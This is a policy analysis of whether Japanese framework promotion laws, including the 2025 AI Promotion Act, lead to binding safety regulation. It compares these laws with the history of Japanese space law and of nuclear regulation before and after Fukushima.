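# Do Framework Promotion Laws Lead to Binding Technology Safety Regulation?

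## What a framework promotion law is, and what would count as binding regulation

A framework promotion law is a statute meant to advance a new technology. It sets principles, calls for a national plan and creates a body to coordinate the ministries, but it doesn't give the state power to compel private companies to make the technology safer. Japan has passed laws with this structure since the 1940s, on subjects including education and outer space. In some of those fields, binding safety rules came later. It is less clear how long those rules took and whether the framework law contributed much to them.

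In May 2025 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an artificial intelligence (AI) law that carries no penalties. Eighteen months later a government panel outlined a bill to add them (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). If the Diet passes that bill in 2027, Japan will have gone from promotion to enforceable duties in about two years. South Korea and Taiwan also have framework laws on AI. Older Japanese laws on space, cybersecurity, consumer protection, personal data, nuclear power and pollution can help show whether such a quick change is normal, but the comparison requires a clear account of what framework promotion laws contain and a fixed definition of "binding".

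### How a basic act is built

The classic Japanese form is the basic act (*kihonhō*), a term that no statute defines. Miyazaki's *「基本法類」の構造分析* (2017), a structural analysis of basic acts and related laws, relies on a description that an official of the lower house's legislative bureau gave the Diet in 2003. The official described a basic act as a law that states the principles and policies for an important field of national policy and sets up the arrangements for pursuing them.

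Most basic acts have the same structure. MLIT's *「基本法」とは*, an information sheet from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, lists the parts in order: general provisions (the purpose, the basic principles and the responsibilities of those concerned), basic measures, and plans. This structure took two decades to settle. According to the administrative law scholar Shiono, whose work Miyazaki builds on, the drafters of the education act began without any general theory of what a basic act should contain. Later drafters added elements as new problems came up, and from the Consumer Protection Basic Act of 1968 onwards there was a roughly standard set. In MLIT's *我が国の基本法一覧*, a table of basic acts by component, the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 has no entry for a national plan or for the responsibilities of businesses. The consumer act, in its amended form, has every component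 in the table except a preamble and penalties.

Japan's AI law does not have "basic act" in its title, but it closely follows the structure of one. The bilingual text, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), opens with a purpose clause about improving citizens' lives and developing the economy. Most of the principles in Article 3 concern research capacity, competitiveness and international cooperation, although one paragraph calls for transparency because misuse of AI could assist crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement. Articles 4 to 8 assign responsibilities to the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. The basic measures in Articles 11 to 17 range from shared computing facilities and datasets to education.

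The last two chapters provide for a national plan and a strategic headquarters that drafts it. The prime minister takes the draft to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes the plan. The prime minister also chairs the headquarters, and every other cabinet minister is a member. In its coordinating role, the headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also ask anyone else, including an AI company, to cooperate if it finds this particularly necessary, but the company may decline.

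It matters little that the AI law's title lacks the words "basic act". The title uses *suishin* ("promotion"), and Miyazaki treats most laws with that word in their titles as members of the same family as basic acts. Miyazaki's method gives a law up to three points for each standard component of a basic act and subtracts up to three if the law has penalties, which Japanese drafters consider out of place in a basic act. Basic acts average about 25 points, and the lowest has 13. *Suishin* laws average about 15, and roughly seven in ten score above the lowest basic act. Translators also use "promotion" for *sokushin*, which typically marks a law that speeds up an existing policy with subsidies, certified plans or special exemptions. Those laws average about 11 points and mostly fall outside the family.

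A law's title can also make it sound less binding than it is. One of the low-scoring *suishin* laws, on condominium management, forbids anyone to run a condominium management business without registering, lets the authorities suspend a business, and punishes violations. It is in substance a licensing law, despite being named a promotion law, so any test of whether a law is binding has to look at its clauses.

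### Equal rank, and a division of labour

A basic act has no special legal force. MLIT's sheet, quoting a dictionary of legislative terms, states that the Diet passes basic acts by vote, as it does other statutes, and that the two do not differ in formal effect. A later Diet can depart from a basic act by passing an ordinary law. Yet the same dictionary entry describes the basic act as "superior" in character to other laws in its field.

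The two statements are consistent if the superiority is practical. In a 1973 passage that Miyazaki quotes, the legal scholar Kikui argued that once a law is named a "basic act", its norms naturally guide related laws in practice, much as a charter would. On this view, officials who draft a new statute in the field will try to keep it consistent with the basic act, and legislators will expect them to. Kikui's argument concerns what the name ought to bring with it, and is not evidence that later laws did follow, or that they followed because of the basic act.

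The laws that are supposed to follow a basic act are called individual acts (*kobetsuhō*). The Cabinet Office's *基本法と個別法の性格について* (2010), prepared for a disability policy reform council, gives the clearest official account of the difference. A basic act gives the principles and direction for decisions in each area of policy, and contains no provisions on citizens' concrete rights and duties. An individual act puts the basic act's policy into practice in one area by setting out the details of each scheme, citizens' concrete rights and duties, and measures to secure them. For safety regulation, these measures are the essential part: inspections, orders, penalties and the power to refuse a licence.

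The division is a drafting convention, and legislators sometimes depart from it. The Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act of 1961 has penalties, according to MLIT's table, while the nuclear and consumer acts have none. The Japanese bill on AI would also depart from the convention by putting enforceable duties in the promotion law itself instead of a separate statute. Binding rules can therefore come from either a new individual act or an amendment to the framework law, so counting only new statutes would miss some cases.

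Some framework laws also contain a clause that points towards further legislation, usually by requiring the government to take the legislative and financial measures that the policy needs. MEXT's *各基本法の法律構成の比較*, an article-by-article comparison by the education ministry, lists such a clause for the disaster act and for the Small and Medium-sized Enterprise Basic Act of 1963, but none for the Atomic Energy Basic Act. A review clause is a weaker version, which requires the government to re-examine the law and act on the result if it sees a need. Miyazaki scores a review clause lower than an instruction to legislate, reasoning that new legislation is not planned from the start.

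Japan's AI law has both an instruction to legislate and a review clause. The instruction, in Article 10, covers measures for promoting AI research and use, so it is hard to read as an order to write safety rules. The review clause is more open. It directs the government to consider international trends and other social and economic changes, and the government is now working on penalties under that clause.

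South Korea uses the same form. *기본법의 입법모델연구* (Park 2006), a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, describes Korean basic acts as consisting mostly of clauses that state policy goals and urge action, leaving the details of rights and duties to individual acts. Park also found it very hard to find a reasoned distinction between basic acts and the many Korean laws with "promotion" or "fostering" in their titles, and concluded that the choice of title largely reflects the drafter's judgement. Park's comparison named only Japan and South Korea as having a distinct class of basic acts, but Taiwan's AI law is also titled a basic act, using the same three characters as the Japanese term.

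Park also saw a weakness in the form. The abstract clauses leave the government wide discretion, and ministries with competing interests may later fail to agree on the implementing law. The purpose of the basic act can then fade.

### Clauses that bind nobody

Most of a framework law consists of two kinds of clause. One is the programme provision, which states a policy goal for the government but creates no enforceable rights or duties. A typical example is Article 13 of Japan's AI law, which commits the state to drawing up guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". A citizen who thinks the guidelines are poor has no claim under the article, and the article does not require companies to follow them.

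A duty of effort also applies to private parties, but it requires only that they try. Under Article 8, citizens "are to endeavor to deepen their understanding and interest" in AI technology. No court or ministry could act against someone for failing to do so.

A mandatory verb does not necessarily make a provision binding. Article 7 says that businesses using AI "must cooperate" with government measures, and its Japanese verb (*shinakereba naranai*) is the one drafters use for real obligations, while Article 8 uses the softer *tsutomeru*, "endeavour". But no article provides for an order or a penalty if a business refuses, so for comparing laws, Article 7 belongs with the duties of effort.

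Critics have asked why a parliament should pass such clauses at all. The legal philosopher Inoue, whom Miyazaki cites, called the growing stock of basic and promotion acts an "inflation of legislation". An opposition member, Sakurauchi, raised the objection in the Diet in October 2014, during debate on a regional revitalisation bill. Sakurauchi said that officials, when asked whether the bill would let the government do anything it could not already do, had answered no. The minister, Ishiba, conceded that the bill did not directly create rights or duties, but argued that it gave a statutory footing to a headquarters that would produce policies, some of which would carry rights and duties. Ishiba added that a headquarters based only on a cabinet decision could disappear under the next cabinet without debate in the Diet. Sakurauchi replied that the headquarters already existed by cabinet decision,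 and that such decisions do not lapse when a cabinet falls.

Miyazaki is sympathetic to these laws but finds part of the minister's legal argument hard to sustain. Miyazaki prefers a democratic argument, that it is valuable for the people's representatives to set the direction of national policy in a statute, even if the statute compels nobody. That may well be right. For safety, however, it matters more whether Ishiba was right to predict that enforceable policies would follow, and that kind of prediction can be checked against what happened in other fields.

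### A scale from no duty to a licence

A duty to report an accident and a ban on operating without a licence are both binding, but they require very different things of a company. The scale below therefore has five levels rather than just "binding" and "non-binding". It ranks a field by the highest level that any statute reaches for the risk in question.

| Level | What the law requires of a private party | If the party refuses | Example |
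|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No duty | Nothing; the clause addresses the government | Nothing | Guidelines under Article 13 of Japan's AI law |
| 1. Duty of effort | To try, or to cooperate | No sanction | Articles 7 and 8 of the same law |
| 2. Duty to report | To inform the state of an incident, or to answer its questions | An order or a penalty | The reporting duty in Japan's draft AI amendment |
| 3. Safety duty | To take measures against harm | An order, and penalties | The safety duty in the same draft |
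| 4. Licence or prior approval | To obtain permission before starting | The activity is unlawful | Registration of condominium management businesses |

Binding duties begin at level 2, and only if refusing to comply has legal consequences. A reporting clause without any sanction belongs at level 1, even if it is worded as a requirement. Level 2 still falls short of full safety regulation, because a company can report a danger without reducing it. Levels 3 and 4 regulate the conduct that causes harm.

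Level 3 covers two designs, which can give quite unequal protection. A law can punish unsafe conduct directly, so that a company commits an offence by neglecting a required precaution, or indirectly, by penalising a company only for disobeying the authorities. The draft on AI takes the indirect approach. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a news report on the working group's outline, a provider that neglected its safety duty could be punished only if it then failed to comply with the government's demands. Such a law is enforceable, but its force depends on officials who notice the problem, understand it and are willing to act.

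The scale measures the text of a law, not how often anyone enforces it. It also doesn't measure how many firms the law covers, so a licence that a handful of firms need ranks above a safety duty that applies to an entire industry. The level alone is a poor guide where such differences affect the judgement on a particular field.

### Counting the years

Two measures of how quickly a field moved are the time from its framework law to its first binding duty (level 2 or higher) and the time from that law to its first dedicated regulator. A dedicated regulator is a body whose main task is to oversee the field and which has legal powers over private parties. A strategic headquarters does not qualify, because it coordinates ministries and can only ask outsiders for help. The two periods are counted separately because a legislature can impose duties long before it creates a specialised body to enforce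 them, and can leave enforcement in the meantime to a ministry that also promotes the industry.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* reports that the Diet approved the AI law on 28 May 2025 and that most of its provisions took effect on 4 June. The chapters on the national plan and the headquarters had to wait for a cabinet order, for which the law allowed up to three months. The gap between enactment and entry into force hardly matters here, but it can be much longer for binding rules, because ministries have to write detailed standards and companies need time to prepare. For example, lawmakers might adopt a safety duty five years after the framework law, but nobody would have to comply until the eighth year if the duty applied only from then. Using the enactment date for some fields and the entry into force for others would make some look faster only because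 they were measured differently. It is more consistent to count from enactment to enactment and give the entry into force separately.

It is harder to say which duty was the "first", because older laws usually already apply to a new technology. In its outline of the AI law on Japanese Law Translation, the Japanese government describes the law as working "along with existing laws and business acts". Other statutes already covered the misuses that Article 3 mentions, such as leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. A bank that used AI in 2024 had enforceable duties under banking law. If those duties counted, the span for AI would be negative, as it would be for any field where older statutes covered the subject before the framework law was passed.

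A workable rule is to count only duties that the legislature adopted after the framework law and aimed at the field's particular risks, and to note older duties alongside. This rule will make regulation look slower than it was in fields where older sector laws dealt with a danger reasonably well, because legislators had less reason to write new ones. When a legislature amends a decades-old safety statute to cover a new technology, whether the duty is new is partly a matter of judgement.

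## The view that framework laws prepare binding rules, and its best example, Japanese space law

Lawyers who advise on framework promotion laws often expect binding duties to come later. On this preparation view, a parliament settles the aims and institutions while it still knows little about a technology, and adds enforceable rules once the risks are clearer. The Future of Privacy Forum calls Japan's AI law "arguably the beginning, not the end, of the conversation". The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, describes it as a "fundamental law" whose instruction to legislate "will enable the government to enact more specific laws" if they become desirable.

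The view makes more sense if it means that binding rules are more likely to follow once a framework law is in place, and that officials will have prepared them better. "Enable" is too strong if taken literally, since the Japanese government could submit a bill on AI safety whether or not Article 10 existed.

There are good reasons to expect this. Rules written too early may fit the technology badly. The Future of Privacy Forum links the AI law to "agile governance", a Japanese approach to digital policy whose supporters argue that rigid rules set in advance soon become obsolete. Principles are also much easier to pass. Namba (2008) reported in *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use* that the Diet approved the Basic Space Act only 13 days after receiving the bill, with about two hours of deliberation in each house. Legislators could hardly have settled safety standards for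 rockets in that time, but they could commit the government to producing them.

That commitment led most clearly to binding law in the field of space. *Current Status of Japan’s Active Development of Space Laws and Systems* (2023), a paper from the International Institute of Space Law, describes Japan as having "long lagged behind other space-faring countries" and then caught up after the basic act. JOI (2024), a legal overview from the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment, also treats the basic act as the starting point for Japan's legislation on space business.

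### From principles to duties, step by step

The process starts with a clause that obliges the government to legislate. The *Basic Space Act* (2008, English text from Japanese Law Translation) has two such clauses. Article 11 requires the government to take whatever legislative, fiscal and other measures its space policies need. Article 35, which has its own chapter, is much more specific. It requires the government to "comprehensively, systematically and promptly" establish regulations on space activities and the legislation needed to carry out space treaties. Both are programme provisions, so their force is political. A minister who still has no bill after several years may have to explain the delay to the Diet.

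A national plan can then set a date for fulfilling the promise. Under Article 24, the plan must in principle contain specific goals and a time frame for reaching them. The prime minister has to assess progress and publish the results, and the government must review the plan from time to time. Because of these reviews, a bill that drops off the agenda under one plan can return in the next.

The bill can also fail because of rivalry between ministries, the problem Park warned about in South Korea. The strategic headquarters for space can address this because, like its AI counterpart, it brings the whole cabinet together under the prime minister. It can therefore tell several ministries to draft a bill together and settle their disputes.

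Cabinet ministers leave the writing of rocket safety standards to experts and officials. Expert panels attached to the headquarters or the Cabinet Office study the treaties and foreign laws, consult companies and propose the main provisions, which officials turn into a bill. The panels remain useful after the law passes, because much of the technical detail goes into government orders, which are easier to change than a statute.

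The last step is a review clause. In Japanese space law, the review clauses that matter are in the individual acts of 2016, not the basic act. Space law therefore can't show whether a review clause in a framework law leads to the first binding duties, but it does show what a review clause can do once duties exist.

### The deadline that passed

The Diet passed the basic act on 21 May 2008, and it took effect on 27 August, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Space Law* (2008). Committees in both houses attached resolutions to it. According to the space lawyer Aoki in *An Enabler or a Barrier?* (2017), both asked for a space activities law within two years of the act's entry into force, which made the deadline August 2010. The wording was soft, though, because the resolution asked the government to "endeavour" to legislate in that time, as the astronomer 石附 quotes it in *宇宙基本法について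 III. 宇宙基本法制定を受けて* (2008).

The mechanism worked well at first. The headquarters had a working group in place by 1 October 2008, five weeks after the act took effect. In a summary of its interim report, *民間宇宙活動の時代に対応した法制度の整備に向けて*, the group gave Article 35 and the Diet's resolutions as the reasons for its work. According to Aoki, the group met six times, finished a draft report in August 2009 and published the final version in March 2010. By then the headquarters' secretariat had also drafted a bill, more than five months before the deadline.

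The government never submitted it. Aoki gives two reasons. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed for most of the previous half century, lost the general election of 30 August 2009, and the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 then changed the Diet's priorities.

These events probably contributed to the delay, but they don't fully explain it. The deadline had already passed six months before the earthquake. The basic act had cross-party support, so the new government had no obvious reason to abandon the bill. The headquarters adopted a new national plan in January 2013, yet Aoki dates the bill's official revival to the next plan, two years later.

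A lack of urgency may be the better explanation. In *宇宙活動法制の今後の検討の進め方について* (2015), the Cabinet Office explained that Japan had until then governed space activity through the state's special supervisory relationship with bodies such as the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), the national space agency. As long as JAXA dominated launches, the state could control them without a licensing system. Few companies were waiting for a licence, so shelving the draft did little harm.

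The Diet's deadline, set in resolutions, was missed, and so was one in the basic act itself. Under the act's supplementary provisions, the government was to arrange, within about a year, for the Cabinet Office to take over the headquarters' administrative work. The Diet did not pass the necessary amendment until September 2015, about six years late.

The plan of January 2015 revived the legislation. Aoki writes that the headquarters replaced the previous plan three years early because the security situation was worsening and the space industry was shrinking. The new plan listed space legislation among the measures to strengthen that industry. It assigned the drafting to the Cabinet Office and three ministries, and set a target of submitting the bills in the 2016 ordinary session of the Diet. It also split the single law proposed in 2010 into two, one for launches and satellites and one for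 satellite images.

This time the government kept to its schedule. The cabinet approved both bills on 4 March 2016, and the Diet passed them on 9 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *宇宙２法の成立について* (2016). They were enacted just under eight and a half years after the framework law, but most of the progress came in the last 22 months.

### What the two acts require

Both acts go straight to level 4 on the scale, which requires a licence or prior approval. The sources for their main terms are Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Launching Spacecraft and Launch Vehicle and Control of Spacecraft* (2016), usually called the Space Activities Act, its *Act on Ensuring Appropriate Handling of Satellite Remote Sensing Data* (2016), and Aoki's analysis.

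| | Space Activities Act | Satellite Remote Sensing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Anyone launching a satellite from Japan or a Japanese ship or aircraft, for each launch; anyone controlling a satellite from Japan, for each satellite | Anyone operating a high-resolution imaging instrument in orbit from a station in Japan, for each instrument |
| Insurance | Launch operators must have insurance, a deposit or equivalent cover; satellite operators need none | No duty |
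| Maximum penalty for acting without a licence | Three years in prison, a fine of ¥3 million, or both | Three years in prison, a fine of ¥1 million, or both |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2018 | Within a year of promulgation on 16 November 2016 |

A launch operator has to satisfy the prime minister, who licenses launches, that the rocket's design is safe. The launch site must have radio equipment that can track the rocket and send a command to end the flight, for example by destroying the rocket if it leaves its path. The operator also submits a launch plan and states what the satellite is for. Aoki reports a standard review time of four to six months for a new type of rocket, and one to three months if the rocket and site already have certificates. The government judges only whether the mission endangers the public or breaches the treaties, not whether it will succeed.

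The duties continue after the licence is granted, and the law penalises unsafe conduct directly. An operator that departs from the approved design or plan, or launches without financial cover, faces up to a year in prison, a ¥1 million fine, or both. Obstructing an inspection can bring a fine of the same size.

If a rocket falls and causes damage on the ground or to aircraft, the launch operator is liable even without fault, and victims can claim only from the operator, not from its suppliers. Insurance pays first, the government may then indemnify the operator up to a ceiling, and the operator bears the rest. The act requires officials to consider the industry's international competitiveness when they set that ceiling. Satellite operators are also liable without fault for damage on the ground, but they don't have to buy insurance and aren't eligible for the indemnity. Aoki suggests that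 the drafters thought such damage was unlikely and wanted to keep costs down for start-ups.

The Remote Sensing Act deals with a different danger, that detailed images might reach terrorists or hostile states. Holders of sensitive data may generally pass it on only to people the prime minister has certified or to approved public bodies. The prime minister can also temporarily forbid holders to share particular images. Some offences apply to conduct outside Japan.

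Some legal duties were older than the 2016 acts. JAXA's suborbital rockets, for example, were already subject to laws on dangerous materials, including the explosives control act of 1950. But no earlier statute had created a general licence for private launches, so the 2016 acts count as the field's first binding rules. The Space Activities Act did not bind companies until it took effect, ten and a half years after the Diet passed the basic act.

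Japan still has no dedicated space regulator. A Cabinet Office secretariat exercises the prime minister's licensing powers, and its Japanese name describes its job as promoting the space development strategy. Article 3 of the Space Activities Act reinforces this double role by requiring the government to consider the industry's technical strength and competitiveness when it enforces the act.

### The review clause and the revision of 2026

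The Space Activities Act required the government to review it five years after it took effect. The five years ended on 15 November 2023, and the Cabinet Office began the review two months later, citing the clause in *宇宙活動法の制度・運用の見直しに係る検討について* (2024). By then, the act had a gap because it defined a launch as putting a satellite into space. A company could test an orbital rocket with a dummy payload, or with nothing on board, without a licence under the act.

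SJAC (2024), the trade association for Japanese aerospace companies, also asked in September 2024 for a prompt revision of the law and more support for the industry. It argued that the existing law was inadequate for reusable rockets, launches at sea and other new methods. The Cabinet Office's summary of the final report on the review, *宇宙活動法の見直しの基本的方向性* (2025), uses launch figures to explain the concern about competition. In 2024 the United States had 153 successful rocket launches carrying satellites and China had 66, while Japan made only five launches.

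The headquarters and the expert panel then acted as one would expect if framework laws prepare binding rules. The headquarters listed the law's gaps among its priorities in May 2024, and an expert subcommittee recommended amending the law in March 2025. Ishiba, who had defended such headquarters in the Diet in 2014, now chaired the space headquarters as prime minister. At its meeting on 30 May 2025, he promised a bill for the next ordinary session, according to the National Law Review. The cabinet approved the bill in March 2026, and the Diet passed it on 11 June, as the lawyer Iijima records in *Overview of the proposed amendments to Japan’s Space Activities Act and beyond* (2026).

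Under the revised act, anyone launching a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit will need a licence, whatever it carries. Objects that nobody can steer once they are in space, such as monuments and memorial capsules, will need a certificate that their structure meets standards against contaminating space. Liability without fault will extend to these launches and objects. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), another law firm, notes that operators will also be forbidden to carry any object their licence does not cover. The changes must take effect by June 2027, and the government must review them about three years later.

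Several activities remain outside the licensing system. Iijima lists re-entry from orbit, suborbital flights, human spaceflight and launches by Japanese companies abroad among the subjects the experts postponed. The government will rely on recommended practices for suborbital flights in the meantime. In *Amendments to Japan’s Space Activities Act and consideration concerning the license system* (2026), Shintani, who sits on the expert subcommittee, describes another omission. Officials proposed certifying launch sites separately from rockets, but several subcommittee members doubted that Japan needed this yet. Sites still had no standard design, so there was little to assess apart from the rockets that would use them. An expert panel can therefore slow regulation as well as prepare it, sometimes for good reasons.

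The revision took about two years and five months from the start of the review, much faster than the first legislation, even though a review clause is the weaker instruction. By 2024 the Cabinet Office had several years' experience running a licensing system, and the industry had new rockets that did not fit the rules. The clause set the timing of the review, but these conditions made it much easier to turn the review into law.

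The revision also changed the basic act, and in this instance the binding law shaped the principles. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the 2026 bill, the government wanted to write "ensuring public safety" expressly into the basic policies on space. The Diet had made public safety a condition for a launch licence nearly ten years before it was added to the basic act.

### What the basic act added

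Japan was obliged to regulate private space activity long before 2008, because it joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Article VI of the treaty, quoted in the Cabinet Office's *宇宙法制関連の現況説明及び今後の進め方* (2015), requires states to authorise and continually supervise the space activities of non-governmental bodies. Under Article VII, a state is also internationally liable if an object launched from its territory damages another country or its people. Because the treaty binds only states, Japan needed a domestic law to pass the obligation on to companies. Its potential liability also gave it a financial reason to want one.

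The Cabinet Office cited the treaty first when it justified the 2016 act, and noted that 21 other countries already had laws to implement it. Few of those countries probably needed a basic act before passing such laws, since Park's comparison found a distinct class of basic acts only in Japan and South Korea. This is the best reason to doubt that Japan's basic act was necessary. But the treaty alone had not led Japan to pass a licensing law in four decades, although there was little private activity to license for most of that time.

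That had changed by 2016. In its summary of the act, the Cabinet Office included pictures of a small rocket from Interstellar Technologies and a satellite from Axelspace, both private Japanese companies, and argued that businesses needed predictable rules. It presented the United States as a model, where the law had reduced business risks by setting clear standards and offering government indemnity, and SpaceX had entered the market. In a 2015 paper, the Cabinet Office had called the planned law "infrastructure" for promoting the industry. A Japanese launch company stood to gain from regulation, because investors and customers could learn from its licence what the state required, and the indemnity would limit a loss that might otherwise ruin it.

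The law's timing fits this demand better than it fits Article 35's duty to legislate. If that duty had determined the timing, the law should have passed in 2010, when the draft was ready. It passed only after private launch and satellite companies had emerged and the government had begun to treat the law as industrial policy. Without the basic act, Japan would probably still have passed a licensing law in the 2010s, though nobody can prove this.

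The basic act made a smaller but real contribution. Article 35 and the Diet's resolutions led officials to work out a licensing system before there was much commercial pressure for one. The headquarters and its plan later let the government revive the project, divide the drafting among ministries and hold them to a deadline. Neither the treaty nor the companies could have provided that coordination.

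The Basic Space Act also affected what the later licensing law contains. An applicant for a launch licence must show that the satellite's purpose complies with the basic principles in Articles 2 to 7 of the act, including peaceful use and care for the environment. Those principles bound no company in 2008, but since 2018 the prime minister has had to refuse a licence to an operator whose satellite conflicts with them. This is the clearest sign in the legal text that the act prepared binding rules, because the later law turned its general principles into conditions that the state can enforce.

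The same influence may have made the law narrower. Article 35 required the new legislation to further private space activity as well as Japan's international interests. The working group's interim proposals would have required Japanese citizens and companies operating abroad to get licences, but the 2016 act covers only satellites controlled from Japan and launches from Japan or from Japanese ships and aircraft. Aoki calls it the most strictly territorial of all national space laws as of 2017. The drafters wanted to spare companies a second licence and doubted that Japan could enforce its rules overseas. But Aoki points out that Japan is still responsible under the treaty for its nationals' activities in space.

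Japanese space law was an unusually favourable case for the view that framework laws prepare binding rules. Article 35 of the basic act explicitly ordered regulation, a treaty also required it, and the companies concerned wanted a licensing system. Japan's AI law also includes an instruction to legislate, but its wording is closer to the general language of the basic act's Article 11 than to Article 35. The space case therefore offers only limited support for expecting the AI instruction to produce safety rules by itself.

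## The view that framework laws take the place of binding rules, and its best example, nuclear power

The Basic Space Act gave Japanese officials a reason to draft a licensing law, and also gave them a headquarters that could hold ministries to a deadline. Critics of framework laws expect the opposite effect in many fields. Their substitution view is that passing such a law makes binding rules less likely, or delays them, because it relieves the political pressure that would otherwise have produced them.

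On this view, a framework law helps legislators when voters worry about a technology and its makers oppose controls. Legislators can show voters a new statute without imposing controls on the makers, and they don't have to decide what the rules should be. An article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says lawmakers often do something similar when they create regulatory agencies, recasting the need for a policy as the need for an institution that can work one out over time. A strategic headquarters fits this description, except that it can't issue rules to companies.

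Japan's 2023 law on promoting public understanding of LGBT people shows how little scrutiny such a law may get. The legal scholar Nukatsuka treats it as a symptom of hollow debate in the Diet in *民主主義における国会審議の再定位*. According to an account that Nukatsuka quotes, the parties spoke mainly to their own supporters, and the lower house committee debated for about two hours before voting the same day. But quick passage alone is weak evidence that binding rules won't follow, because the Basic Space Act passed almost as hastily and did lead to a licensing law.

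The next step in the argument is that the public stops paying attention. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that regulatory laws often reassure a large, unorganised public while well-organised industries keep the material benefits. *Hidden in Plain View* (2004), written for the book's fortieth anniversary, discusses its influence on the study of law and society. For example, a 1995 German law on summer smog did little about the smog, but press attention to the subject then fell much faster than interest in environmental problems usually fades.

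A law that reassures the public may do some good if people exaggerate a danger, but if the danger is real, the reassurance removes a reason to provide protection. Langlois (2009), in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, a blog post named after Edelman's book, connects such reassurance with the legal scholar Amitai Aviram's idea of "bias arbitrage", in which someone profits from narrowing the gap between a real risk and the public's perception of it.

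Finally, the new institutions acquire a stake in the industry's growth. Officials whose plans, budgets and reputations depend on wider use of a technology have reason to see controls as an obstacle. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026) summarises a review in which Wang and Yokoyama make a version of this argument about Japan's AI law. They warn that writing promotion into a statute may create "path dependencies", established habits and interests that resist regulation even when circumstances call for it. They see a partial remedy in the yearly revision of the national AI plan, which continued through a change of prime minister. But revising the plan can change only the government's own priorities, and the Diet would still have to pass a law to impose duties on companies.

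### Legislative inflation and symbolic laws

The Japanese debate is mostly about the number of these laws. Miyazaki counted 49 basic acts from 1948 to the end of 2015, about six in ten of them proposed by members of the Diet rather than the cabinet. From 1989 to 2015, members introduced 120 bills for basic acts, including those that failed. Inoue complained of "inflation", meaning that members were mass-producing declarations that hardly needed a statute.

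Miyazaki replies that Inoue applies a test meant for cabinet bills. The cabinet can set policy through orders and cabinet decisions, so it should explain why it also needs a statute. Members of the Diet have no such tools, and a statute may be their only way to give the government a direction. They are also freer than ministries to take up problems that cross ministerial boundaries. In August 2015, 11 of the Cabinet Office's 17 special bodies existed under basic or promotion laws, and nine of those 11 came from members' bills. Miyazaki's argument explains well why the laws multiplied. But promotion laws have also created many permanent offices, which worries supporters of the substitution view.

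Another critic, the legal scholar Kawasaki (2014), comes closer to that view in *「唯一の立法機関」の法的な意味・射程*, a study of the Diet's constitutional role as the sole law-making body. Kawasaki argues that passing a statute tends to become an end in itself because statutes are such effective political advertisements. In Kawasaki's view, a statute should at least direct somebody, even if only a government office, to do something, and one that merely records a hope abuses the statutory form.

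French courts can act on this principle. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2004 that a statute must have normative content, and in 2005 it struck down a provision on the future of schools for lacking it. Kawasaki finds no such requirement in Japan's constitution. Most framework laws would meet one anyway, since they instruct the government to write a plan.

Whether framework laws count as "symbolic legislation" depends on the definition. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control*, a chapter on judicial review, requires deception, meaning that the law can't achieve its declared purpose but can achieve a hidden one. Few framework promotion laws meet that test, because anyone who reads them can see that they impose no enforceable duties. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* (2006), a magazine article on British legislation, applies a looser test, which is whether a law aims mainly at reassurance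 rather than "redress, prevention or punishment". A framework law could meet this test if ministers presented it as protection. But reassurance is a normal aim of government. *Symbolic Policy*, a study of European responses to Covid-19 and French responses to terrorism, describes how leaders use symbols to foster solidarity as well as to claim legitimacy. Reassurance becomes a problem when it replaces protection that people need.

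These theories explain why framework laws might take the place of binding rules, but not whether they do. Even when no binding law follows a basic act, the act may not be the reason, because legislators may never have wanted rules in that field. Nuclear power is a stronger test because the danger was obvious, the state promoted the industry for decades, and investigators later obtained the regulators' records.

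### Binding rules within eighteen months

The Diet passed the Atomic Energy Basic Act in December 1955. The act aimed to secure energy for the future, advance science and promote industry by encouraging the development and use of nuclear power. It restricted nuclear activities to peaceful purposes and provided for an Atomic Energy Commission to plan policy. It contained no general instruction to pass further laws, but it required anyone who wanted to build a reactor to obey regulations that a separate law would set out.

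That law, the Reactor Regulation Act, followed in June 1957, about a year and a half after the framework law. In space, the gap was almost eight and a half years. The act required a builder to get the prime minister's permission for a reactor, with criminal penalties for failing to do so, which puts it at level 4 on the scale. Japan's first research reactor started up in August 1957, so the rules were in place on paper before the country had a working reactor.

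This is hard to reconcile with the simple substitution view, because legislators who had just taken credit for a promotion law still passed a licensing law almost at once. The hazard was probably one reason. A decade after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Diet members were unlikely to treat radioactive material as an ordinary industrial input.

The weakness was that the ministry promoting nuclear power, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), also applied the rules. When the government reorganised its ministries in 2001, it placed a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside METI. NISA's staff reviewed and inspected commercial reactors, but the METI minister had the power to license them. A Nuclear Safety Commission outside the ministry checked NISA's work but could only give advice.

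### What the Diet's investigators found

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, operated by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactor cores were damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Diet then created an independent commission of inquiry, the first in Japan's constitutional history, and gave it the means to obtain documents. Its members and staff interviewed 1,167 people.

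*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described their relationship as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control.

Before 2011, NISA told the operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout, the complete loss of power that disabled the plant that year, saying that it was unlikely and that other precautions existed. It then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving it out. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence, after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

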